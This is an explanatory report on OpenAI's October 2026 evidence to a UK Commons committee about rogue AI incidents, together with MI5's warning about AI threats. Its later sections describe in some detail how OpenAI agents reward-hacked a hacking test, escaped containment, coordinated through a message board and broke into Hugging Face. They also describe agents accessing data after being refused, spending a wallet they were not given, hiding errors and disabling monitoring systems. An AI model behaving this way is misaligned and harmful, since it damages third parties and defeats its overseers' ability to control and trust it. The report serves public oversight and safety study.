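# OpenAI's evidence to UK MPs on AI security risks and MI5's warning of October 2026

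## What happened on 13 October 2026, and who was involved?

On Tuesday 13 October 2026, two public events in London dealt with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). At Thames House, the headquarters of the security service MI5, Director General Sir Ken McCallum gave his annual speech on threats to the United Kingdom and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. In Parliament, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing with AI companies. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, could not assure the MPs that no more incidents of its AI acting without permission would come to light. MI5 and the Committee organised their events separately, and the Committee's witness list included nobody from MI5, but some news outlets reported the two events together.

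### The Committee and its powers

The House of Commons appoints select committees of MPs to examine particular areas of government. One of these, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Committee), covers the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name and its public bodies. The Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists eleven members as of November 2026: seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, is the chair.

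The Committee's powers come mainly from the House's Standing Order No. 152. It can call for witnesses and documents, and publish reports with recommendations. It can also take oral evidence by questioning witnesses in recorded sessions, and Parliament later publishes the transcripts. It cannot make law, fine a company or order a developer to withdraw an AI model. The government must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The Committee also cannot compel a witness who stays abroad, which limits its reach because most of the companies concerned have their headquarters in the United States.

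A later exchange with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, illustrates how this works in practice. The evaluation organisation METR had examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the public version of its report had passages redacted. Byrne asked for the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same subject line, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee.

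### MI5 and the AI Security Institute

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) describes MI5 as Britain's domestic security and counterintelligence agency. MI5 investigates terrorism and hostile activity by foreign states inside the country. It does not license AI companies or approve their products.

The Director General gives a threat update regularly. In 2022 McCallum spoke to an invited audience in the same building about terrorism, Russia, China and Iran, according to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). AI was one of several subjects in the 2026 speech, and Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists it after Russia and Iran.

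The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that examines frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government established it in November 2023, and by October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, both before and after release, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI is not a regulator, and the same answer describes its testing as voluntary collaboration with developers. The Committee later wrote that a voluntary arrangement does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or learn of an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

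AISI's early access to new models differed in two cases from September 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, according to a statement quoted in Lloyd (2026), *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Financial Times reported that AISI did not get early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* repeated that report and added that a limited number of vetted American organisations had received a restricted version of the model. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). If the Financial Times was right about Mythos 5.1, this is the usual practice, with at least one exception.

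### Misuse and loss of control

Both events touched on two kinds of danger that are easily confused. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm and the software does what they want. Reuters reported from the speech that MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

Loss of control is harm or danger that arises because an AI system acts against or outside the intentions of those responsible for it. An AI agent is a model that takes actions with software tools, often over many steps, rather than only answering questions. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents escaped containment, the technical limits that should have kept them inside a test environment. Another Commons committee raised the case with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The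 press tends to call such an event a "rogue AI" incident, a loose label for any case in which an AI system takes actions that its developer or user did not authorise.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or check who its customers are, and the police and MI5 can pursue the people responsible. Those measures don't help when an agent leaves its test environment without anyone intending it to. In that case, it is largely up to the developer to build stronger containment, monitor the agent more closely and tell others when something goes wrong. The categories can overlap, since a criminal's agent might go further than instructed, but the Committee names misuse and loss of control as separate risks, and McCallum spoke about both.

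### How the hearing came about

In July, the Committee asked AISI for a meeting as part of an earlier inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. It got no confirmation until September, and the date then offered fell in the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote that "this was not a trivial request" in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete.

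The subject became much more prominent that week. City AM reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and a colleague had warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. On 16 September Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulating AI. The same day, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had been invited to give evidence to Parliament. The agenda for 13 October does not list him. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne on 23 September, welcoming the plan for a hearing on "trust and AI security" and writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

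By then the invitations were public. On 22 September the Committee released its letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, and announced that it had invited AISI too. The notice, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), gives a sample of possible questions:

- whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release;
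- whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, including deceptive behaviour, the circumvention of safeguards, unauthorised replication (an AI system copying itself without permission) and signs that human control may be failing;
- what stops competition between companies, or between countries, from driving safety standards down, and which international requirements should be mandatory.

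The examples in the question on incident reporting mostly concern loss of control. The sample includes nothing about terrorists or biological weapons, which were prominent in the AI part of McCallum's speech. The MPs were preparing to ask what companies should be required to do and whether anyone could enforce those requirements.

*OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Byrne also asked in the letters what would force a company to halt development of a powerful model, and whether regulators should be able to block a release. He wrote that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers had shown Britain's policy framework to be "not yet fit for the future", and that trust had become "the core issue in our inquiry". The headline's word "summoned" is too strong, because the Committee invited the companies and asked them to confirm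 by 29 September that an appropriate representative would attend.

### The day and the witnesses

McCallum spoke before any witness was due to give evidence to the Committee. CNN had published a report of his speech, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026), by 1.34pm London time. The Committee met in private at 1.15pm in the Grimond Room of Portcullis House, a parliamentary office building, and was due to begin its public session at 2pm.

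The agenda, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), names eleven witnesses in three panels.

| Planned start | Witness | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive Director, AI Futures Project |
| | Aengus Lynch | AI researcher |
| | Steven Adler | Co-founder and Chief Scientist, Guidelight AI Standards |
| | Geoffrey Irving | Co-founder and Chief Scientist, Resolution |
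| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith | Policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic |
| | Tom Duff Gordon | Vice-president and policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, OpenAI |
| | Owen Larter | Senior Director, Google DeepMind |
| | Rob Sherman | Vice President, Global Policy, Meta |
| 4pm | Henry de Zoete | Director, AI Security Institute |
| | Cat Little | Permanent Secretary, Cabinet Office |
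| | Alexandra Jones | Director General for Science, Innovation and Growth, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

The hearing opened with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained that they had left over safety concerns. The Committee put their evidence to the company representatives straight afterwards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave this account the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). At 3.49pm, when the companies' panel was due to be under way, City AM published Koopman's (2026) account of the opening evidence, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*.

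Byrne had written to four executives, but only Duff Gordon was on the agenda. Anthropic put forward Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, in place of White. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sent Larter instead of Koray Kavukcuoglu, the senior vice-president the Committee had invited, and Sherman took the place of Meta's regional head, Derya Matras. Duff Gordon, Booth-Smith and Sherman all held policy posts. A head of policy can speak for a company and make commitments on its behalf, but does not normally run its tests or investigate its incidents, so Duff Gordon may have had limited first-hand knowledge of them.

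### How the press joined the two events

On 14 October, the Singapore broadcaster CNA described both events in one sentence. The description of its video report, *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026), says MI5 named AI misuse as a potential threat "as senior executives" from the four companies testified. That timing is loose, because the speech came before the public hearing. Two days later, the technology news site The Next Web published the fullest account linking the two events, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). Its headline links the new centre to OpenAI's evidence, and the summary beneath connects them with the words "The same day".

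The two outlets paired slightly different things. CNA's description mentions only misuse, while Constantin begins with McCallum's remark that humans have no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". That remark is about AI itself and is much closer to the incidents that worried the MPs.

The Committee also made a connection to MI5's warning. Its statement of 14 October refers to "extreme risk warnings from the highest levels of national and international security", without naming McCallum. In November it cited his speech by name when referring to the interest of "rogue actors" in AI. "Rogue" there describes people, not software as in the headlines about OpenAI.

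No source shows that MI5 and OpenAI coordinated the content or timing of their statements. The Committee chose the hearing date and announced it three weeks in advance, and OpenAI attended at its invitation. McCallum's speech was part of a yearly series. MI5's reason for choosing that Tuesday is not on record, so it may have timed the speech deliberately, but the known facts can be explained without assuming that it did.

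The one institutional link in the sources is AISI. Its director was a witness on the final panel, and its specialists contribute to MI5's new centre alongside staff from the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, Constantin reported. Such cooperation began before October. In a March answer to Parliament, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that AISI works with the national security community as well as with companies.

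## What did OpenAI tell the MPs?

OpenAI refused to give the MPs a guarantee about rogue AI, in an answer that made the headlines. "I cannot assure the committee," the company said, as Constantin reported three days later. According to the summary beneath the headline, the answer was that more rogue AI incidents may come to light. This wording comes from the press, not from the official transcript, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised on 14 October would be available "shortly".

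### The words and the speaker

The words "I cannot assure the committee" are OpenAI's, but the part about further incidents is a journalist's paraphrase. The summary attributes the quotation to the company and doesn't identify the speaker, the MP who asked or the question. The speaker was almost certainly Tom Duff Gordon, the only person from OpenAI on the Committee's agenda.

The meaning of the reply depends heavily on the question. The reply was about OpenAI's openness if an MP asked whether the company had now disclosed everything it knew, but about its control over its models if the MP asked whether such a thing could happen again. Constantin's headline, "more incidents may come", suggests new events, while the summary's phrase "come to light" suggests past ones, although it would also fit an incident that had not yet occurred on 13 October.

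On either reading, OpenAI declined to promise that there are no more incidents, but it did not say that there are some or that more are likely. Knowingly misleading a select committee can be a contempt of the House of Commons, so a witness has good reason not to promise what he cannot verify. A company that had never had an incident might have given the same reply. OpenAI's reply is more significant because of what its chief executive had said a week earlier.

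### Altman's statement of early October

In the first episode of its podcast Decoded, Politico asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he knew of other rogue behaviour that the company had not made public. He replied that OpenAI was "in the process of disclosing more incidents" (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 6 October 2026). He added that he knew of nothing else as severe as the cases already public, which included an attempt by OpenAI models to break into a US Department of Education website.

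Altman also explained why the rest had not yet been made public. Some of the cases involved security flaws, so OpenAI was giving the affected organisations time to fix them, and it often left the announcement to those organisations. Security researchers commonly work this way, because announcing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers find it. The practice is awkward for a parliamentary committee, because OpenAI can know of an incident and have a defensible reason not to describe it at a public hearing, and the first public account may come from the victim.

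He also argued that OpenAI was disclosing more than its peers would. He said many companies would not disclose that a model had used a password someone had posted online, or had exploited a well-known flaw that most sites had already patched. If he is right, a growing list of incidents partly reflects a low threshold for reporting and is a poor measure of how often the models misbehave. But the argument also benefits OpenAI, because it makes each new disclosure look like evidence of thoroughness, and outsiders cannot test it without seeing what other firms have left out.

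Altman's statement and the answer to the MPs are consistent. OpenAI had already announced that more incidents would be published, so a promise on 13 October that none would come to light would have contradicted its own chief executive. But Altman confirmed that further incidents existed, while the reported answer to the MPs only left the possibility open. Duff Gordon may have mentioned the pending disclosures in the rest of his answer. If he didn't, he told the MPs less than Altman had told Politico's listeners.

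In the interview, Altman said only that he knew of no coming case as serious as those already public. The summary of Constantin's article leaves out this qualification and says that none of the coming cases is as serious. An incident that OpenAI had not yet found, or one that looked minor until the victim investigated, could turn out to be worse without making Altman's statement false. He did not promise that nothing worse would emerge, so OpenAI was not retracting anything he had said when it refused to give the MPs an assurance.

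### What OpenAI did and did not claim

A short summary of the hearing can easily turn "more incidents may come to light" into "the worst is still to come". At least four different claims fall in that range, and the evidence that OpenAI made each one varies.

| Claim | Did OpenAI make it to the MPs? | Nearest other statement |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed incidents may already exist | Yes, in the sense that it would not rule them out | Altman confirmed that there were more to disclose |
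| New incidents may happen | By implication | Altman called the known cases "like a sign of things to come" |
| Future incidents may be worse | Not in the reported words | OpenAI's policy work calls for stronger rules as AI becomes more capable |
| The worst risks of AI lie ahead | Not in the reported words | Byrne's description of the former employees' evidence |

A US senator had already raised the possibility of undisclosed incidents. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) published a list of questions for OpenAI about its agents. Researchers investigating the hijacking of a German website had suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June and had acted to cut off access. Blumenthal asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites for coordination, and why it had not disclosed those incidents. The researchers' suggestion does not prove that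 OpenAI concealed anything, but it gave legislators a reason to ask about past incidents as well as future risks.

OpenAI did not promise that no more incidents would come to light. Such a promise would have meant that no new incidents would happen, or at least that nobody would find out about them, so withholding it implied that new ones could happen. Altman was more direct. He gave "a sign of things to come" as his reason for being thorough about disclosure, which only makes sense if he expected more cases of the same general kind.

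Altman's remark on severity concerned cases that had already happened, and the reported words include no prediction that future incidents would be worse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on cybersecurity, recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them "as capabilities evolve". It is reasonable to infer that the company thinks a more capable model could do more damage if it escaped control, but this is an inference about OpenAI's general outlook and does not make the answer on 13 October a forecast.

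In his statement the day after the hearing, Byrne referred to "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead", attributing them to the former employees. He separately criticised the evidence from OpenAI and its competitors, describing it as "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", according to the Committee.

Daniel Kokotajlo used similar language, telling the MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", Koopman reported. Kokotajlo, whom Koopman's headline calls an "ex-OpenAI researcher", was not speaking for OpenAI. He had resigned because he no longer believed that the company would behave responsibly.

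The Committee's November report seems to follow the same division. It states that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks, citing answers to questions numbered between 6 and 23. Those answers probably came from the former employees and not from OpenAI, because the former employees were due to appear first at the 13 October hearing, which opened the inquiry.

Neither Koopman nor Constantin reports OpenAI saying that the worst risks lie ahead. The description of Smith's video report for CNA doesn't either, and mentions only that executives from the four companies testified. The confusion may come from Constantin's article, which also covers Sir Ken McCallum's speech and reports that the misuse he worries about most, involving biological weapons, has not happened yet. A reader could have mistakenly attributed his concern to OpenAI.

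### Compulsory testing and the rules OpenAI would accept

Press coverage of OpenAI's evidence concentrated on the rogue incidents. The Committee had also said in advance that it would ask about compulsory testing, incident reporting and international rules, and on the day it questioned all four companies about their work with AISI. OpenAI's publications and its dealings with US lawmakers show where the company stood on most of these subjects. They indicate the policy Duff Gordon was there to represent, but they were not evidence to the Committee and do not show what he told the MPs.

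A month before the hearing, OpenAI had asked the US Congress for mandatory national AI regulation, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The request covered testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", meaning checks a model would have to pass before release. Under the proposed rules, a developer's duties would depend on what its model could do.

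This nearly answers the Committee's first published question, about who decides which models need independent testing. A company that wants the law to set the test can hardly insist on deciding alone. But OpenAI addressed its request to American legislators, and supporting a US federal law does not commit it to accepting a separate British one. The policy paper on cybersecurity favours "harmonized frameworks" for the transparency and accountability of AI developers. A company could cite that principle to support a British law that matched the American rules, or to oppose one that went further.

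In the same paper, OpenAI wants governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. AISI already evaluates models before deployment in Britain, but it has no power to block a release when an evaluation goes badly. The kind of gate OpenAI proposed to Congress would require someone to have that power, so the company seems to have accepted that someone should, at least in the United States.

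Independent assessment also depends on what outsiders are allowed to see and disclose. In the Politico interview, Altman declined to comment on three safety researchers who had reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. According to Constantin, he said the company still believed in working with outside testers but expected confidentiality. A law requiring independent testing would have to specify whether testers could publish their findings if the developer objected.

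In its cybersecurity paper, OpenAI argues that governments should require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier model developers, the services that host and run models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users. It also criticises weak access controls and underfunded maintenance in ordinary software. There is a practical case for such a broad requirement, because an escaped agent does less harm when the systems it reaches are well defended. The requirement would also move some of the burden onto organisations that had no part in building or releasing the agent.

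When Politico asked about a lawsuit over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Altman said he didn't know enough about the law to judge whether OpenAI was liable. But he accepted that companies offering such models would need a liability framework, perhaps a new one for AI training.

The Committee also asked in its notice what would stop competition from driving safety standards down. OpenAI's answer in the paper was to combine collective action among the leading developers with government measures to change their incentives, make monitoring and coordination easier, and encourage international collaboration. OpenAI called this "pacing the frontier" and promised concrete proposals "soon", but had not yet said which rule it would accept.

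### Incident reporting

OpenAI had started to report incidents voluntarily before it appeared in Parliament. In mid-September it disclosed six new cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The disclosures were part of a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. In some cases the models hid errors.

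Hidden errors are close to the "deceptive behaviour" that the Committee listed among the things companies might have to report by law. OpenAI had asked Congress to make incident reporting mandatory, so Duff Gordon could have agreed to the principle without contradicting company policy. The details are harder, because under a voluntary framework OpenAI decides which events qualify, how much to reveal and when, and a legal duty would take away at least some of those decisions. OpenAI's request to Congress does not settle how many it would give up in Britain.

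Altman's reason for delay is a weaker argument against requiring companies to inform the authorities than against requiring them to inform the public. A company could immediately tell a government body about an incident in confidence, then publish the details after the affected organisation had fixed the flaw. The Committee could therefore fully accept his explanation and still recommend compulsory reporting.

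### Containment and the use of unreleased models

Testing before release would not have prevented the escape in July, because the escape happened inside the company. According to OpenAI's published account, models running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' hacking abilities. That makes the failure of the isolation more serious, since it was the main remaining barrier.

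OpenAI told US lawmakers in writing what it does when containment fails. The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 September that automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually aims for a system of graded responses in which severe cases trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

The 30-minute rule usefully makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. But an agent can do a great deal in half an hour, and the 30 minutes start only when monitoring detects something. Senator Blumenthal's questions concerned the second problem. He wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged its Astra model would be harder to monitor and more prone to attempting to evade monitoring, and he asked why the company had released it weeks after OpenAI agents were caught evading safeguards. According to the list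 from his office, he also asked whether OpenAI had assessed how technical changes to Astra would affect oversight and record-keeping. A rule about how quickly staff respond to alerts offers less protection if they can see less of what a model is doing.

Two weeks before the hearing, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This went further on unreleased models than the Committee's published question about testing. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks that other safety-critical industries already use.

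Such a requirement would apply months before a model reached the public, when AISI might not know that the model existed. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The text does not specify who should impose the requirement or check the documents. Without an outside body in that role, the company would be checking its own documents.

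OpenAI set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* five weeks after the hearing, on the day the Committee published its report. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. When its staff start to use a model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, it tries to protect against misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model. The document also has a section on incident response and disclosure. The division into stages matches the MPs' concern that danger can arise before release, but OpenAI wrote the document after giving evidence, so it cannot show what Duff Gordon told them in October.

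### Written evidence

No source records a written submission from OpenAI to the inquiry, or a follow-up letter on its answers. The Committee planned to call for written evidence on particular subjects, and did not open with a general call. It also planned to return to unresolved questions through correspondence and further hearings. Its November report lists published written evidence, so it had received some by then.

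In its correspondence with American lawmakers, OpenAI gave a specific account of its alerts and its 30-minute rule but refused to send the logs of what its agents had done. Representative Greg Casar criticised the refusal and accused OpenAI of not taking the incidents seriously enough, The Next Web reported. A similar written account would tell MPs how OpenAI intends to catch a rogue agent, but they would need someone independent to examine the logs to check whether the company had missed any.

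## Which incidents lay behind the questions, and why could OpenAI not rule out more?

The most serious incident behind the MPs' questions took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a week after it ended, and by then Hugging Face had already announced it. Over the next three months OpenAI disclosed a series of smaller cases, many of which it had discovered long after they happened.

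### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, the model has to attack a program and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

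The agents broke into Hugging Face because they were looking for the answers to the test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to go beyond its limits.

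Most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had also obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some agents had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

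The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it as an improvised message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these credentials and further flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into them.

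Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts on other online services. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

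Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that AI-assisted monitoring flagged it and that staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a victim examining an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face used a freely downloadable model instead.

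On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own security alert came two days later. On 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

The known harm was small compared with the access the agents had gained. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though on 16 July it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. OpenAI later reported that its agents had copied some private test data into public view and altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a working product. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and reported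 the intrusion to law enforcement.

### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

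On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the package service knocked it offline. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They made repairs and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the repairs did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although staff had identified the board the week before.

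OpenAI also had software for reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but was not running the software on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so the claim does not show how well it would catch something unfamiliar. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June they had let the test continue.

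After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company isolated its test environments more strongly and began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. It is drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is also training models to stop, or ask for help, when a task is impossible.

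OpenAI found that agents run with the instructions and software setup of its commercial products could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is reassuring for ordinary customers but less so for internal research, where OpenAI deliberately switches off some safeguards and may use models more capable than any it sells.

### The other cases OpenAI disclosed

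On 28 July OpenAI said that, "based on our review to date", it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, while OpenAI's update consisted of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, together with an independent report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Even then, the headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) referred to "what OpenAI still hasn't disclosed".

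Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed the next case on 4 September. They reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo quoted the company as writing that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

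According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), one of the six cases that OpenAI published in mid-September concerned the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". A week later, outsiders again found attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed. The research organisation Transluce identified attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Its findings also suggested that OpenAI's agents might have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as recently as September, after the company had tightened its controls.

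By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of serious incidents may have been lower, since one episode can affect several organisations and some contacts may have been trivial. The notifications help to explain why Altman was promising further disclosures in early October.

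Four more arrived in the week of the hearing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported them on 16 October. All four dated from June, and OpenAI had not learned of three of them until August or September. It rated two as critical:

- A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had refused it access. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, and went ahead.
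- A model that was looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

In another of the four cases, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. It had found the wallet's details, which were publicly available, and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

OpenAI knew of all four cases before the hearing on 13 October, so it could not have promised the MPs that no more incidents would come to light unless it had already published them. Its disclosure page then listed 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October. Most were from May or June, but this may be partly because OpenAI had searched those months most thoroughly.

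The disclosures continued after the hearing. On 21 October, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that OpenAI had announced that its agents had switched off parts of the system it used to watch for misbehaviour. Such a case weakens any assurance, because the company would normally rely on that system to learn what its agents had done.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

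On 28 September, two weeks before the hearing, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Constantin reported that when Politico asked Altman about the pause, he gave no specifics but said he expected each new model to be more reliable than the last.

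Outside experts welcomed the decision, with reservations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that testing agents one at a time does not always predict how a group will behave. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents achieved much of what they did by sharing discoveries, which supports his point. He also said OpenAI had released too little information to judge how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

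The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can find a fault before release and that the company will sometimes accept a delay. But delaying a release does not prevent an escape inside the laboratory, like the one in July.

### How developers find incidents, and what they miss

Automated monitoring is the fastest way to find a rogue agent. Software checks the agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, and raises an alarm or intervenes. After incidents of its own, Anthropic built a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

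A monitor cannot catch anything in runs it does not cover, as happened at OpenAI in July. It can also fail to recognise a new kind of behaviour, or raise an alarm that staff misjudge. Software that grades an agent's work has similar weaknesses. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In the incident of 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

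Grading mistakes during training can make later incidents more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argued that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the model for it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found some evidence of this. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, and training had rewarded some of these attempts. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

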